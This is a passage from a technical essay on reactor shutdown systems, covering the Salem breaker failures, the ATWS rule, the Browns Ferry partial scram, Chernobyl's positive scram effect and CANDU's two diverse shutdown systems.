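A quick manual trip can therefore hide the failure of the automatic one. The better the operators are, the less likely they are to notice from the plant's behaviour that only the manual trip is working. The remedy is to check after every trip what the automatic and manual paths each did and when, even if the reactor shut down as it should.

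### Why the manual switch worked

A latch holds a trip breaker closed against a strong spring. Lifting the trip bar releases the latch, and the spring forces the contacts apart. The undervoltage device and the shunt device both move this bar. In the undervoltage device, current through an electromagnet holds back a spring, and when the current stops, the spring drives a lever up against the bar. The shunt device's electromagnet carries no current until a trip, when current makes it pull on a linkage that releases the latch.

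The shunt device has more force to spare because its coil carries current only for the moment it takes to open the breaker. An undervoltage coil carries current for as long as the breaker is closed, so designers have to limit the device's strength to keep the coil cool.

In 1983 the automatic signal at Salem acted only on the undervoltage coils. Tests after the second event showed that the protection logic was sound and the undervoltage devices were at fault. The manual switch acted on both kinds of coil, and the shunt coils opened the breakers. The fail-safe principle protects against a dead battery or a broken wire, but it did not help at Salem because the part that failed was the mechanism that should have moved when the current stopped.

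The operators' command opened the breakers only because the switch was wired to the shunt coil, for which the safety analysis took no credit. If the switch had fed the protection logic instead, the command would have depended on the same undervoltage devices as the automatic signal, and the breakers would probably have stayed closed.

The two paths still shared the trip bar, the latch and the contacts. If a breaker had jammed at any of these points, neither path could have opened it, although opening one of the two breakers was enough to shut down the reactor. If the breakers failed to open, Salem's procedure provided for auxiliary operators to open them by hand at the equipment or trip the motor-generator sets that supply the rod drives, which would drop the rods even with both breakers closed. Dircks found no evidence that the auxiliary operators had been trained for either task.

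### Why two breakers failed together

The two undervoltage devices were of the same design and had gone without proper maintenance for the same length of time. The Franklin Research Center examined the equipment for the NRC and, in interim findings that Dircks includes, reported no sign that anyone had lubricated the devices between their manufacture in about 1972 and January 1983. In 1974, after a breaker of this type failed a test at the Robinson plant, Westinghouse had recommended cleaning and light lubrication every six months. Salem's owner said it had not known of the advice.

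The devices also operated far more often than their designers probably intended. Franklin's investigator thought that one in ordinary industrial use might operate 20 or 30 times in its life. Each one at Salem operated about 50 times a year, or perhaps 400 to 500 times by 1983. Testing finds faults but also uses up some of the remaining life of a device like this, and since August 1982 the plant had opened the breakers every week with the shunt coil, which jarred the undervoltage latches and may have nicked their surfaces.

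One of Franklin's trials shows how small the margin had become. Franklin's engineers fitted an undervoltage device from Unit 2 to a breaker and released it by hand. On the first two attempts, the latch released and the lever rose to the trip bar, but the breaker stayed closed. It opened on the third and fourth. Westinghouse's manufacturing limit for the force needed to lift the bar was 31 ounces. Franklin gives 38 ounces for one of the Unit 1 breakers, though the utility later reported that all four met the limit.

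One breaker at Unit 2 had failed a test in August 1982, and one had failed to open during a real trip on 6 January 1983. Workers then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the Unit 1 devices under the supervision of a Westinghouse representative, but they used a lubricant that Westinghouse did not recommend. The breakers were missing from the plant's list of equipment, and the work order wrongly classed the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality department never reviewed it. Both breakers worked on 20 February but failed two days later.

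The exact cause of the failure is less certain than short accounts usually suggest. Westinghouse examined one of the failed devices, found a bent spring and a badly set adjustment screw but no excessive wear, and blamed maintenance. Franklin examined a different device and found wear, differences in manufacture, and rough latch surfaces that the factory seemed not to have honed. By then someone had lubricated the Unit 1 devices, and nobody could make them fail again. The NRC's staff concluded that the main cause was wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance, and that several other factors contributed. That seems the best reading of the evidence, but lubricating the devices had destroyed some of it. The agency later wrote instructions for preserving evidence after an incident.

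NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of how near the events came to core damage, allows an estimate of what the shared cause does to redundancy. Its model gives the first breaker a 0.0015 probability of failing on demand. If the second breaker were independent, both would fail about once in 440,000 demands:

0.0015 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.0000023

The model instead gives the second breaker a 0.19 probability of failing once the first has failed:

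0.0015 × 0.19 ≈ 0.00028

This is about once in 3,500 demands, or more than a hundred times as often. The second breaker reduces the risk about fivefold, but it would reduce it several hundredfold if the two breakers failed independently.

The model the NRC used for both events gives each a core damage probability of 0.0023, given that both breakers had failed. This includes a one-in-ten chance that the operators would not trip the reactor. Without any manual trip, the probability would be 0.023. The NRC warns that the model may not suit a reactor at such low power, where less cooling water and fewer relief valves might have been enough.

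The failed automatic trip could have been more dangerous at higher power. In most pressurized-water reactors, warmer coolant lowers reactivity, so power falls when feedwater is lost. Salem's owner reported that, at some time before the first event, warmer coolant raised reactivity when all rods were out. The NRC notes that if the normal lowering effect had been too weak above 25% power, coolant pressure might have exceeded 3,200 pounds per square inch, about a third above the normal trip setpoint.

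### Repairs to the breakers and the reviews

Before Salem could restart, its owner fitted new undervoltage devices, each of which had to open without fail 25 times at the factory and ten more on the breaker. Maintenance workers now also had to measure the force each device exerted and the force needed to lift the trip bar. If the first was less than twice the second, they had to declare the breaker inoperable. Operators had to test the undervoltage trip, the shunt trip and the manual switches separately before each startup. The staff rejected a proposal to keep testing the shunt trip every week, because the tests would cause extra wear.

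The new operating procedure removed the pause for assessment. If the first-signal panel and the protection display both showed a trip demand, the operators had to trip the reactor at once. The displays were not ideal for this. NRC staff saw at least ten apparently burned-out bulbs on the protection display, and the tile marking the first signal lit up pink among white ones. Under the new procedure, operators didn't have to pick out the pink tile, only notice that some reactor-trip tile was lit.

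Other plants had similar equipment. Single breakers had already failed at Robinson, Connecticut Yankee, Prairie Island and St. Lucie, and after Salem a meeting record from the NRC mentions problems with two other types of breaker, at McGuire and San Onofre. In July 1983 the agency wrote to every reactor owner. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), usually known as Generic Letter 83-28, covered four areas:

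- After an unplanned shutdown, the owner had to establish its cause and whether the safety equipment had worked before restarting.
- Owners had to identify safety-related parts correctly in their records and keep the manufacturers' advice up to date.
- Workers had to test safety equipment after maintenance, before returning it to service.
- Owners of pressurized-water reactors had to maintain and test their trip breakers, and the shunt trip had to act automatically wherever the trip system used circuit breakers.

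Owners had 120 days to report their plans under oath, and could decline an item only if they gave a safety reason. The NRC also had the shunt devices in Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants reclassified as safety-related, and called for independent tests of the diverse trip features while a plant is running. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992), a supplement to the letter, dropped two of the original items, life testing and periodic replacement of the breakers.

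The automatic shunt trip was the most important change to the equipment. Let U be the probability that the undervoltage devices fail, H the probability that the shunt devices fail, and m the probability that the operators do not act in time. If the logic and the breakers are otherwise sound and the failures are independent, the old arrangement failed with probability

U × (H + m − Hm)

and the new one fails with probability U × H. Suppose, for illustration, that H is 0.01 and m is 0.1. The bracket is then 0.109, and the change makes a failure to trip about eleven times less likely. It also means that the manual switch no longer reaches any coil that the automatic signal does not. Its remaining advantage is that it bypasses the sensors and the logic, so it is most useful when one of those has failed.

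### The ATWS rule

Regulators had worried about anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) for years before Salem. In July 1983, Dircks asked the commissioners to approve a rule on them in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Dircks, 1983). The commissioners published the rule in June 1984 as section 50.62 of the NRC's regulations. The rule defines an ATWS as an expected disturbance followed by failure of the trip portion of the protection system. Both Salem events fit that definition, even though the operators shut the reactor down.

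The rule applies to commercial light-water reactors and sets requirements by reactor type. The table follows the August 2026 eCFR text of *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*.

| Reactor type | Required equipment | Where it must be diverse and independent from the trip system |
|---|---|---|
| All pressurized-water reactors | Automatic start of auxiliary feedwater, and automatic turbine trip | From sensor output to final actuation device |
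| Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox reactors, in addition | A diverse scram system | From sensor output to interruption of power to the rods |
| Boiling-water reactors | Alternate rod injection, with redundant exhaust valves | From sensor output to final actuation device |
| Boiling-water reactors | Standby liquid control, which injects boron | Not specified |
| Boiling-water reactors | Automatic trip of the recirculation pumps | Not specified |

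The equipment in the first row gives people time to find another way of inserting the rods, but does not shut the reactor down. A turbine trip stops the turbine from drawing steam, which saves water in the steam generators, and auxiliary feedwater replaces what boils away. In the worst case that Dircks considered for Salem, tripping the turbine within about a minute and a half of losing feedwater kept the coolant pressure within design limits even if the rods never moved.

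In boiling-water reactors, air pressure holds the trip valves shut, and alternate rod injection opens them by releasing the air through separate exhaust valves. It does not work if the water that drives the rods has nowhere to go, as at Browns Ferry in 1980. Standby liquid control does not need the rods. Its effect must at least match that of pumping 86 gallons a minute of a 13% sodium pentaborate solution into a vessel 251 inches across. It must start automatically in plants with construction permits issued after 26 July 1984, and in older plants already built with an automatic start. In the rest, an operator may have to start it. Stopping the recirculation pumps slows the flow through the core, so more of the water turns to steam and reactivity falls.

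Every path in the table that must be independent begins at the sensor's output, so the backup may share a sensor with the main trip system, and one false reading could affect both. A diverse scram system must be separate all the way to the interruption of power to the rods, a requirement that covers the part of the chain that failed at Salem. The owner of Waterford 3 in Louisiana, one of the plants that needed such a system, described its design in Waterford Steam Electric Station's *Compliance with 10CFR50.62* (1988) and undertook to make it diverse "to the extent reasonable and practicable".

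Westinghouse plants, including Salem, do not have to install a diverse scram system. After the Salem events, the NRC's staff proposed an amendment to make the Westinghouse trip system more diverse, but the rule's 2026 text does not require this. These plants rely on the automatic shunt trip from the generic letter, which opens the same breakers. If the breakers stay closed, the plants rely on the feedwater and turbine equipment.

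The NRC later concluded that the rule had reduced the risk at a reasonable cost, but it was less sure how reliable the protection systems themselves were. The rule requires the backup to be independent of the trip system but does not mention the control system, so a designer could build the backup partly from control equipment and still comply with this section. This gap matters for autonomous control, because sharing that equipment would be a poor choice in a reactor where the controller is the most likely source of the disturbance.

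## Browns Ferry, 1980, and Chernobyl, 1986: manual trips that failed

At Salem the manual switch activated a coil that still worked, and the rods fell in by gravity. In two other cases the operators' command reached the rod system, but the rods did not respond as intended. On 28 June 1980, many of the rods at Browns Ferry Unit 3, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama, stopped partway in. On 26 April 1986, an operator at Chernobyl Unit 4, in Soviet Ukraine, pressed the trip button, and a power surge destroyed the reactor within seconds.

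### Browns Ferry: rods with nowhere to send their water

Browns Ferry Unit 3 was shutting down so that workers could repair a leak in its feedwater piping. The procedure called for a manual trip once power had fallen to about 30%. *Fission Stories #107* (Lochbaum, 2012) describes an operator pressing two pushbuttons, which should have put all 185 rods into the core within seconds. The rods on the west side went in, but many on the east side stopped, some after hardly moving. The control panel showed a blue light for every rod, which meant that both of the rod's trip valves had opened and so the electrical signal had reached them.

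The usual count of rods that failed to insert fully is 76, though the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, first reported about 68 to the NRC on 30 June. Three days later, NRC's *Failure of 76 of 185 Control Rods to Fully Insert* (1980), a bulletin to other plants, gave 76. The NRC inspectors who interviewed the operators and examined the plant's records reached the same figure, so it is the better one. They add that six of the 76 had stopped so close to full insertion that the gap made no practical difference to reactivity.

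Each rod in such a reactor has its own piston drive and its own accumulator, a tank of water at about 1,500 pounds per square inch. On a trip, an inlet valve admits this water below the piston, and an outlet valve releases the water above it into the scram discharge volume, a set of large pipes that should be empty and at atmospheric pressure. According to NRC's *BWR Scram Discharge Volume Systems*, these pipes must have room for the water from all the drives. If they fill too early, the pressure above each piston rises until it balances the pressure below, and the rod stops.

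The Browns Ferry pipes held about 600 gallons, or 3.3 gallons for each drive, according to Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*. A full stroke releases only 0.75 gallons, so the pipes normally have plenty of room. About half the drives emptied into pipes on the east side and the rest into pipes on the west. Lanik, who worked in the NRC office that analysed operating experience, estimates that the east side had only about 40 gallons of free space when the operator pressed the buttons. That left 0.43 gallons for each of the roughly 92 drives on that side, a little over half of what a full stroke releases even if no seal leaks.

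The timing of an alarm supports this explanation. Switches that detect high water in the system had taken 42 to 54 seconds to respond after earlier trips but only 19 this time, so the pipes must already have been nearly full.

### Four trips in fourteen minutes

Pressing the buttons again would not have moved the rods further. While the outlet valves are open, two or three gallons of water a minute leak past the seals of each drive, which fills the pipes within two minutes. The operators first had to cancel the trip, which required bypassing a separate automatic trip on high water level. Cancelling the trip closed the outlet valves and opened the drains. The operators then had to let some water out before they tripped the reactor again. The table is based on the NRC inspection report.

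| Trip | Time (a.m.) | Draining time beforehand | Rods still partly out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, manual | 1:31:16 | None | 76 |
| Second, manual | 1:37:20 | 94 seconds | 59 |
| Third, manual | 1:39:12 | 53 seconds | 47 |
| Fourth, automatic | 1:45:17 | 160 seconds | 0 |

The fourth trip came when an operator moved the bypass switch back to normal while the water level was still high. The inspectors did not think it mattered that this trip was automatic, because a manual trip would have worked just as well after 160 seconds of draining.

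Lanik checked the explanation against the second and third trips. At the normal drainage rate of 11.6 gallons a minute, the first two pauses would have freed about 18 and 10 gallons of space. He estimated from tests of rod drives, assuming high seal leakage, that the observed rod movements would have needed about 20.5 and 9 gallons. The figures agree well for such a rough calculation, which suggests that the drain was working normally by then.

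Between trips, the operators tried to drive the rods in individually with the ordinary controls, but an interlock prevented this. It enforced a fixed sequence of rod movements at low power, and because the partial trip had left so many rods out of sequence, it blocked the selection of any rod, even for insertion. The interlock was meant to prevent dangerous withdrawals, but it also removed one means of shutting down the reactor. A safer design would let operators override it for insertion after a trip.

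The partial trip stopped the chain reaction in the core as a whole. The inspectors found no sign that it restarted or that any fuel was damaged, and the east side was producing less than 1% of its full-power heat. However, nobody could immediately show that the core had the required shutdown margin of 0.0038, and readings from detectors inside the core did not rule out that a small region had been critical on its own. The operators had time to try repeatedly partly because power was already low when they began.

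### Why nobody knew about the water

The level switches were in a separate tank on the west side, not in the pipes themselves. The east pipes drained into it through a line two inches wide and about 150 feet long. The line dropped only 19 inches, so water moved through it slowly, while the tank emptied quickly through its own drain. The east pipes could therefore fill while the tank stayed almost empty. The three levels of warning, at 3, 25 and 50 gallons, all depended on water reaching the tank.

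The source of the water is still uncertain. It may have been left over from a trip on 7 June. Nearly three weeks after the event, the NRC thought something had probably blocked the vent or the drain, but workers who cut open the piping found no blockage. They measured a brief vacuum when they first tested the vent line, but could not reproduce it. Lanik notes that the pressure of the first trip, or the investigation itself, might have cleared a blockage. If so, the evidence was lost, as it was at Salem when workers lubricated the breakers.

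Lanik's office also found that a single blockage on the west side could have let both sets of pipes fill unnoticed, which could have disabled every rod. The plant's 185 drives had separate valves and accumulators, but all relied on the same drainage system. Counting the drives or testing the trip buttons and valves would not reveal this common-cause failure.

### What the NRC changed

The first measures were inspections, special tests and a vent opening directly into the air of the reactor building. Browns Ferry installed ultrasonic sensors on the pipes to detect water, and the NRC required continuous monitoring at other plants with similar systems. The NRC also called for procedures and training for partial and complete trip failures, because the Browns Ferry emergency instructions had not covered them.

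While reviewing these measures, Lanik's office found another way the pipes could fill. If the air pressure that holds the trip valves shut fell gradually, many outlet valves could open slightly and leak without moving their rods. A leak of two gallons a minute from each of the 185 drives would total 370 gallons a minute, enough to fill the 600-gallon system in under two minutes. Loss of air pressure can also disturb the plant, so the reactor might need a trip just as it was losing the ability to trip. In January 1981 the NRC ordered plants to install an automatic trip on low air pressure, rather than rely on operators, so that the rods would be driven in before the pipes filled.

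Under the permanent changes that followed, water had to flow freely from the pipes to the level instruments, and the instruments had to trip the reactor while enough space remained, even if one of them failed or a sensing line was blocked. The vent and drain lines needed additional valves because a valve that stayed open after a trip could let reactor water escape. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 80-17* records that all 23 operating boiling-water reactors covered by the bulletin eventually met its requirements.

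### Chernobyl: the reactor before the trip

Chernobyl Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and water boils in separate fuel channels. The water's main effect on the chain reaction is to absorb neutrons, so reactivity can rise when more of it turns to steam. In most American reactors the water also slows the neutrons, and more steam lowers reactivity. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gives calculations in which losing all the water from an RBMK with partly used fuel would add reactivity equal to four to five times β. Adding β alone is enough to make a critical reactor critical on prompt neutrons.

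The 1992 report is usually called INSAG-7, after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which wrote it. It revised INSAG-1, the group's 1986 account of the Chernobyl accident, and includes two Soviet investigations from 1991. A commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg carried out one of them.

On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had planned to run the test at 700 MW of heat, but shortly after midnight power fell to about 30 MW, for reasons that remain unclear. As xenon built up in the core, the operators withdrew more control rods to compensate and stabilized the reactor at only 200 MW, about 6% of full power. The water entering the core was very close to boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.

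RBMK operators used the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the absorption still available from inserted rods as a number of standard rods. A low margin means that most rods are out of the core. The instructions required a shutdown if the margin fell to 15 rods. Calculations after the accident put it at between six and eight just before the test.

The operators could not easily have known this. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes to go through its measurements. The protection system did not use the result. The staff understood the limit mainly as a way to keep power evenly distributed, and nobody had told them that the trip depended on it.

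### The AZ-5 button and the positive scram effect

The emergency shutdown button at Chernobyl, AZ-5 (EPS-5 in the English text of INSAG-7), sent the emergency rods and the manual control rods into the core together. A fully withdrawn rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in because it had to push through water in a narrow channel. At Browns Ferry, a rod normally completed 90% of its travel in less than three seconds.

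Most rods had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorbing part. When operators withdrew a rod, the displacer kept water out of the space the absorber had left. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the displacer increased the difference in reactivity between an inserted rod and a withdrawn one.

The graphite displacer was shorter than the seven-metre core. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. As the rod began to descend, the absorber entered at the top and reduced reactivity there, while the graphite pushed water out of the bottom and increased reactivity there. At the rod speed of 0.4 metres a second, it would take about three seconds to replace the lower column of water.

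Whether a trip first reduced or increased the total reactivity depended on how power was distributed in the core and how many rods started from the top. At Chernobyl, xenon had suppressed the reaction in the middle of the core, and the upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors. Power in the lower half could therefore rise even as the rods shut down the upper half. Engineers call this the positive scram effect.

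The Shteynberg commission cites calculations of how the margin changes the effect of a trip. With a margin of about 30 rods, a trip quickly removes a lot of reactivity. At 15 rods, it removes less than β in the first six seconds. At seven rods, it adds reactivity for the first eight seconds. For comparison, the example trip calculated at the start removes nearly eight times β at once.

### The last minute at Chernobyl

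The test began at 1:23:04 a.m., when the operators shut off steam to the turbine and four of the eight main pumps began to slow. An operator pressed AZ-5 at 1:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power was too high and rising too fast. At 1:23:49 another alarm indicated a pressure rise around the core, a sign that a fuel channel had burst. According to the operating log for 1:24, there were severe shocks, and the rods had stopped before reaching the bottom.

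The commission concludes that steam from the burst channels partly lifted the structure above the core and jammed the rods about halfway in. Three or four badly damaged fuel assemblies would have been enough to start this. Once the rods had jammed, no command could have moved them.

Investigators broadly agree on this sequence, the faulty design of the rods and the dangerous state of the core, but disagree about what started the surge. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* gives two possibilities. Slower pumps and slightly warmer water may have caused self-reinforcing boiling at the bottom of the core, or the rods may have started the surge when they began to move.

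The Shteynberg commission blamed the rods. It found nothing in the records that required a trip between the start of the test and the moment the button was pressed. Separate Soviet and American calculations suggested that the slowing pumps had added very little reactivity by then. The Kurchatov Institute, which had been scientific manager of the RBMK programme, compared 13 possible explanations with the plant's data and found that only the one involving the rods' displacers fitted.

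The institute that designed the reactor agreed that the rods could cause local surges, but calculated that these were too small to damage the fuel. It argued that something else, such as a disturbance in the pumps, must have contributed. In a reply to INSAG-7 published in Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, denied that the pumps had broken down and blamed the reactor's design. Both the institute and Dyatlov had a stake in the answer, so their calculations and evidence matter more than their conclusions.

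The calculations cannot settle the matter. Three Soviet computer models of the trip gave peak powers of about 3.5, 9 and 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed. In another set of calculations, changing the assumed starting power distribution by 20% roughly doubled the power 6.5 seconds into the trip. The plant's main recording program did not record power or reactivity, so there are no detailed measurements to test the models against.

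Knowing why the operator pressed the button would help identify the cause of the surge. If the test had reached its planned end, the rods are the more likely cause. If someone had seen power rising, the surge may already have begun. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the operator acted on the foreman's instructions, but that does not explain why the foreman gave them, and the commission could not establish the reason.

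The IAEA group considers that steam probably added some reactivity as the flow fell, and that the rods were probably a decisive contributor, but that nobody may ever know for certain. This fits the evidence better than the claim that the button caused the explosion. The uncertainty makes little difference to the design of a trip system, because a trip that can add reactivity when operators need it most is unacceptable even if something else started the surge.

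### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

In August 1986, Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the accident had resulted from an extremely unlikely combination of operator violations. They did not mention the effect of the rods, and INSAG-1 largely accepted their account. Western analysts then found that steam alone did not easily explain the published power surge and looked for another source of reactivity. Soviet experts acknowledged the positive scram effect in 1987.

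INSAG-7 withdrew several charges against the operators. For example, no rule had prohibited running below 700 MW. The operators had also disabled an automatic trip that would have acted when both turbines stopped. INSAG-1 had claimed that this trip would have saved the reactor. But it would have moved the same rods as the manual trip, and INSAG-7 concluded that it might only have destroyed the reactor sooner. INSAG-7 still criticized the staff for running with too low a margin and for changing the test conditions on the spot.

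Engineers had known about the rods' effect since late 1983, when they measured it during startup tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4. The designers told other plants that they would limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150, but the limit never appeared in the operating instructions. It might not have been enough, because the commission found that it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

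The Soviet rules already required the emergency system to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably when someone pressed its buttons. The plant had the buttons, but its shutdown system did not meet this requirement in every state the reactor could reach.

After the accident, according to information given to the IAEA group, the owners of the remaining RBMKs fitted new rods without the lower column of water and cut the full insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds. They also added 24 fast rods that could reduce reactivity by more than twice β in less than 2.5 seconds. Additional fixed absorbers and more highly enriched fuel reduced the effect of steam, and a new rule prohibited steady operation below 700 MW.

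### Where an independent button stops helping

A manual trip protects against faults in the equipment it bypasses. The Browns Ferry buttons opened the trip valves and AZ-5 set the rods moving, so a more direct connection would not have prevented either failure. In the formula for two trip paths that share equipment, s is the probability that a shared part fails, which includes flaws of this kind. If the pipes are already full or the rods add reactivity, s is effectively one for that trip, however reliable the button and the operator are.

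Chernobyl also shows how normal control can weaken a trip without any fault in the wiring. The operators used many of the same rods to hold power steady and to shut the reactor down, so each withdrawal changed the effect of the next trip. An autonomous controller could weaken a trip in the same way, even if it were electrically separate from the protection system and sent it no data. Even with well-designed rods, a trip starts slowly if all the absorbers are outside the core, because the first part of their travel removes little reactivity.

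A safety analysis therefore has to cover the trip from every rod pattern the controller can produce, including ones a human operator would be unlikely to choose. If some of those patterns make the trip too weak or too slow, the protection system needs to prevent them or trip the reactor before it reaches them. A limit in the controller's software would not be enough, since the controller might be the part that has failed. Another approach is to reserve some rods for shutdown and give the controller no means of moving them.

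Testing also has to check more than the signal. The lights at Browns Ferry correctly showed that the valves had opened, but only the rod positions showed that the trip had failed. A second shutdown system gives stronger protection against flaws that affect all the rods, if it uses a different physical principle and acts quickly enough to replace the first.

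## CANDU reactors: two shutdown systems that work by different physical means

A CANDU reactor has one shutdown system that drops absorber rods into the core and another that injects a liquid absorber. Either can stop the chain reaction alone, so a flaw that stops every rod would not necessarily prevent shutdown. In REGDOC-2.5.2, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) now requires new reactor designs in general to have two separate, independent and diverse means of shutdown. At least one must act quickly, and at least one must be able to hold the core subcritical in its most reactive condition.

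The second means of shutdown does not have to be fast if analysis shows that the reactor would stay within its limits even when the fast system fails during an expected disturbance or a design-basis accident. Most CANDU reactors would have trouble meeting this condition because of how they respond to a loss of coolant.

### Why losing coolant adds reactivity

CANDU reactors use natural uranium fuel and heavy water, whose hydrogen is mostly deuterium. The heavy water that cools the fuel is separate from the moderator, the heavy water that slows the neutrons, as Charak and Kier explain in *CANDU Reactors, Their Regulation in Canada*, a 1995 report for the NRC. Hot, pressurized coolant flows through horizontal tubes that contain the fuel. The moderator is cool and close to atmospheric pressure, and it surrounds these tubes in a tank called the calandria.

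If a coolant pipe breaks, the water in the tubes turns to steam or escapes, but the moderator stays in place and keeps slowing neutrons. Reactivity then rises, as it could at Chernobyl. Engineers call this a positive void effect.

Canadian engineers measure reactivity in mk, where 1 mk is 0.001, or 100 pcm. With β at 0.006, a typical CANDU value, a reactor becomes critical on prompt neutrons alone at 6 mk. *Safety Systems* (2009), a Canadian course text, estimates that a large loss-of-coolant accident adds about 4 mk a second, enough to reach that point in 1.5 seconds. It also estimates that the centre of the fuel will not melt if the net addition stays below about 6 mk. A shutdown system must therefore start to take effect within about a second and reverse the rise by 1.5 seconds. To do this, it must remove tens of mk a second, and a person cannot react in time to help.

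The long prompt neutron lifetime in a CANDU reactor, which Charak and Kier give as 0.9 milliseconds, makes the task easier. If reactivity exceeds β by 1 mk, the prompt neutrons multiply power by e about every 0.9 seconds. With the 0.1-millisecond lifetime used earlier for ordinary reactors, this would take 0.1 seconds. The rise in power also gives the neutron detectors an early signal that coolant is escaping.

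### How Canada came to require two systems

Charak and Kier trace the Canadian approach to 1952, when a serious accident at the NRX research reactor convinced engineers that even well-designed and well-built systems fail. Canadian designers came to divide a plant into process systems, which run it from day to day, and special safety systems, which act when the process systems are not enough. The control system, called the regulating system in a CANDU plant, is a process system. The special safety systems are the two shutdown systems, emergency core cooling, and containment.

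The NRX accident also made designers lose confidence in shutdown rods. The first CANDU power reactors shut down by draining the moderator through large valves at the bottom of the calandria. *Safety Systems* describes this method as highly reliable but rather slow for large cores. Draining also removed water that might have helped cool the fuel channels in an emergency. The Pickering A plant used rods again, in addition to drain valves, and later plants combined rods with liquid injection.

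In January 1977, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), the CNSC's predecessor, set out its policy on two shutdown systems in a document known as R-10. CSA Group's *CSA N290.1:13 (R2023)* (2013), the Canadian industry standard for shutdown systems, incorporates R-10's relevant requirements.

The AECB's other targets help explain why one shutdown system was not enough. Canadian practice allowed a serious failure of the process systems at most once in three years, and each special safety system could be unavailable at most a thousandth of the time. If every such process failure needed a trip, a reactor with a single shutdown system could fail to shut down once in 3,000 years, or about once in 115 years across the 26 CANDU reactors operating in 2026. This is too often for a reactor in which a failed trip after a large pipe break could melt fuel within seconds.

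Greenpeace's *Risks of Operating CANDU 6 Nuclear Power Plants* warns that these reactors could still experience a violent power excursion. The positive void effect makes this physically possible, but both shutdown systems would have to fail or act too late after a large pipe break. The dispute over this danger is therefore mainly about how likely the two systems are to fail together.

### The first system: rods that fall from above

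Shutdown system 1 has 26 or 28 rods, depending on the plant, which hang above the core on cables. Each can fall into a perforated guide tube in the moderator, between the rows of fuel channels. The rods therefore enter the low-pressure moderator and do not have to enter the high-pressure coolant.

Bereznai's *Special Safety Systems* describes the sequence in a computerized version of the design. Three channels, D, E and F, each have their own sensors, power supply and trip computer. They measure nine kinds of variable, including neutron power, how fast it is rising, and coolant flow and pressure. A channel trips when any variable passes its setpoint or when the channel loses power.

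Relays then compare the three channels and, if any two have tripped, cut the current to the electric clutches that hold the rods up. Springs push the rods through the first part of their travel, and they fall the rest of the way under gravity. The system must insert its reactivity within two seconds. A power failure also releases the clutches, so the design is fail-safe.

When fully inserted, the rods remove about 70 mk of reactivity, nearly 12 times β. The formula from the worked trip at the beginning shows that an instantaneous insertion would at first reduce fission power to 6/(6 + 70), or about 8%, of its earlier level.

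A small pipe break inside the core determines how much reactivity the rods must be able to remove. After a long shutdown, the xenon in the fuel has decayed, and operators dissolve a neutron absorber in the moderator to compensate. If a fuel channel and the tube around it break during the next startup, coolant without the absorber can displace the moderator and add reactivity. *Safety Systems* describes an analysis of the first 15 minutes, after which operators can be expected to add more absorber manually. During that time, the rods must keep the core at least 5 mk below criticality, even with the two most effective rods missing. After an automatic trip in this accident, the reactor may therefore need manual action to stay shut down.

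### The second system: gadolinium injected from the side

Shutdown system 2 injects a solution of gadolinium nitrate, a strong neutron absorber, into the moderator. Tanks outside the reactor vault hold the solution. A pipe connects each tank to a horizontal nozzle that crosses the calandria at right angles to the fuel channels.

Three separate channels, G, H and J, control the injection. When two of them detect the same variable beyond its setpoint, they open quick-acting valves between a tank of high-pressure helium and the tanks of solution. Air pressure normally holds these valves closed; if the air or electricity fails, springs open them. The helium pushes the solution into the nozzles, which spray it into the moderator through four rows of holes. A plastic ball floating in each tank falls as the liquid leaves and seals the outlet so the helium does not follow.

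The gadolinium keeps spreading until it removes more than 200 mk. The same formula then gives a fission power below 3% of the starting level, and the reactor has far more shutdown margin than the rods provide. Bereznai reports that the system would keep over 90% of its effectiveness even at half the normal concentration. The path from the tanks to the moderator has no closed valves that could jam, but the solution slowly diffuses towards the core, and operators have to flush it back about twice a year.

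The safety analysis assumes that some equipment in each system fails. Koclas's *Reactor Control and Simulation* describes calculations in which the two most effective of 28 rods stay out of the core, or the most effective of six injection lines does not work. Each system must still be able to stop the chain reaction by itself.

The two systems also use different voting logic. The first drops the rods when any two channels trip, even on different variables. The second injects gadolinium into the moderator only when two channels trip on the same variable. If one channel in each system had a faulty pressure reading and another had a faulty flow reading, both pointing towards a trip, the first system would shut down the reactor and the second would not act. The stricter logic suits the second system because a false injection causes a longer outage. Removing the gadolinium takes almost two days,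 whereas operators can restart after a rod trip if they do so within about 20 minutes, before xenon builds up too far.

### Buttons, sensors and the regulating computers

Operators can trip either system by hand from the main control room or the secondary control area, which has separate equipment in case a fire or other event disables the main room. The AECB also required an earthquake-resistant area from which operators could activate each system. If the first system does not work, the operators' procedures may direct them to trip it by hand, trip the second system, or drop the absorbers that normally help regulate power.

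The CNSC accepts a manual trip as one of the ways to detect and respond to an accident, but only if operators have a clear indication and enough time. *Safety Systems* gives a typical minimum of 15 minutes. Bereznai's list of trips for different accidents includes manual ones as a backup for slow events such as a loss of moderator cooling. The CNSC requires that operators be unable to stop an automatic shutdown once it has begun.

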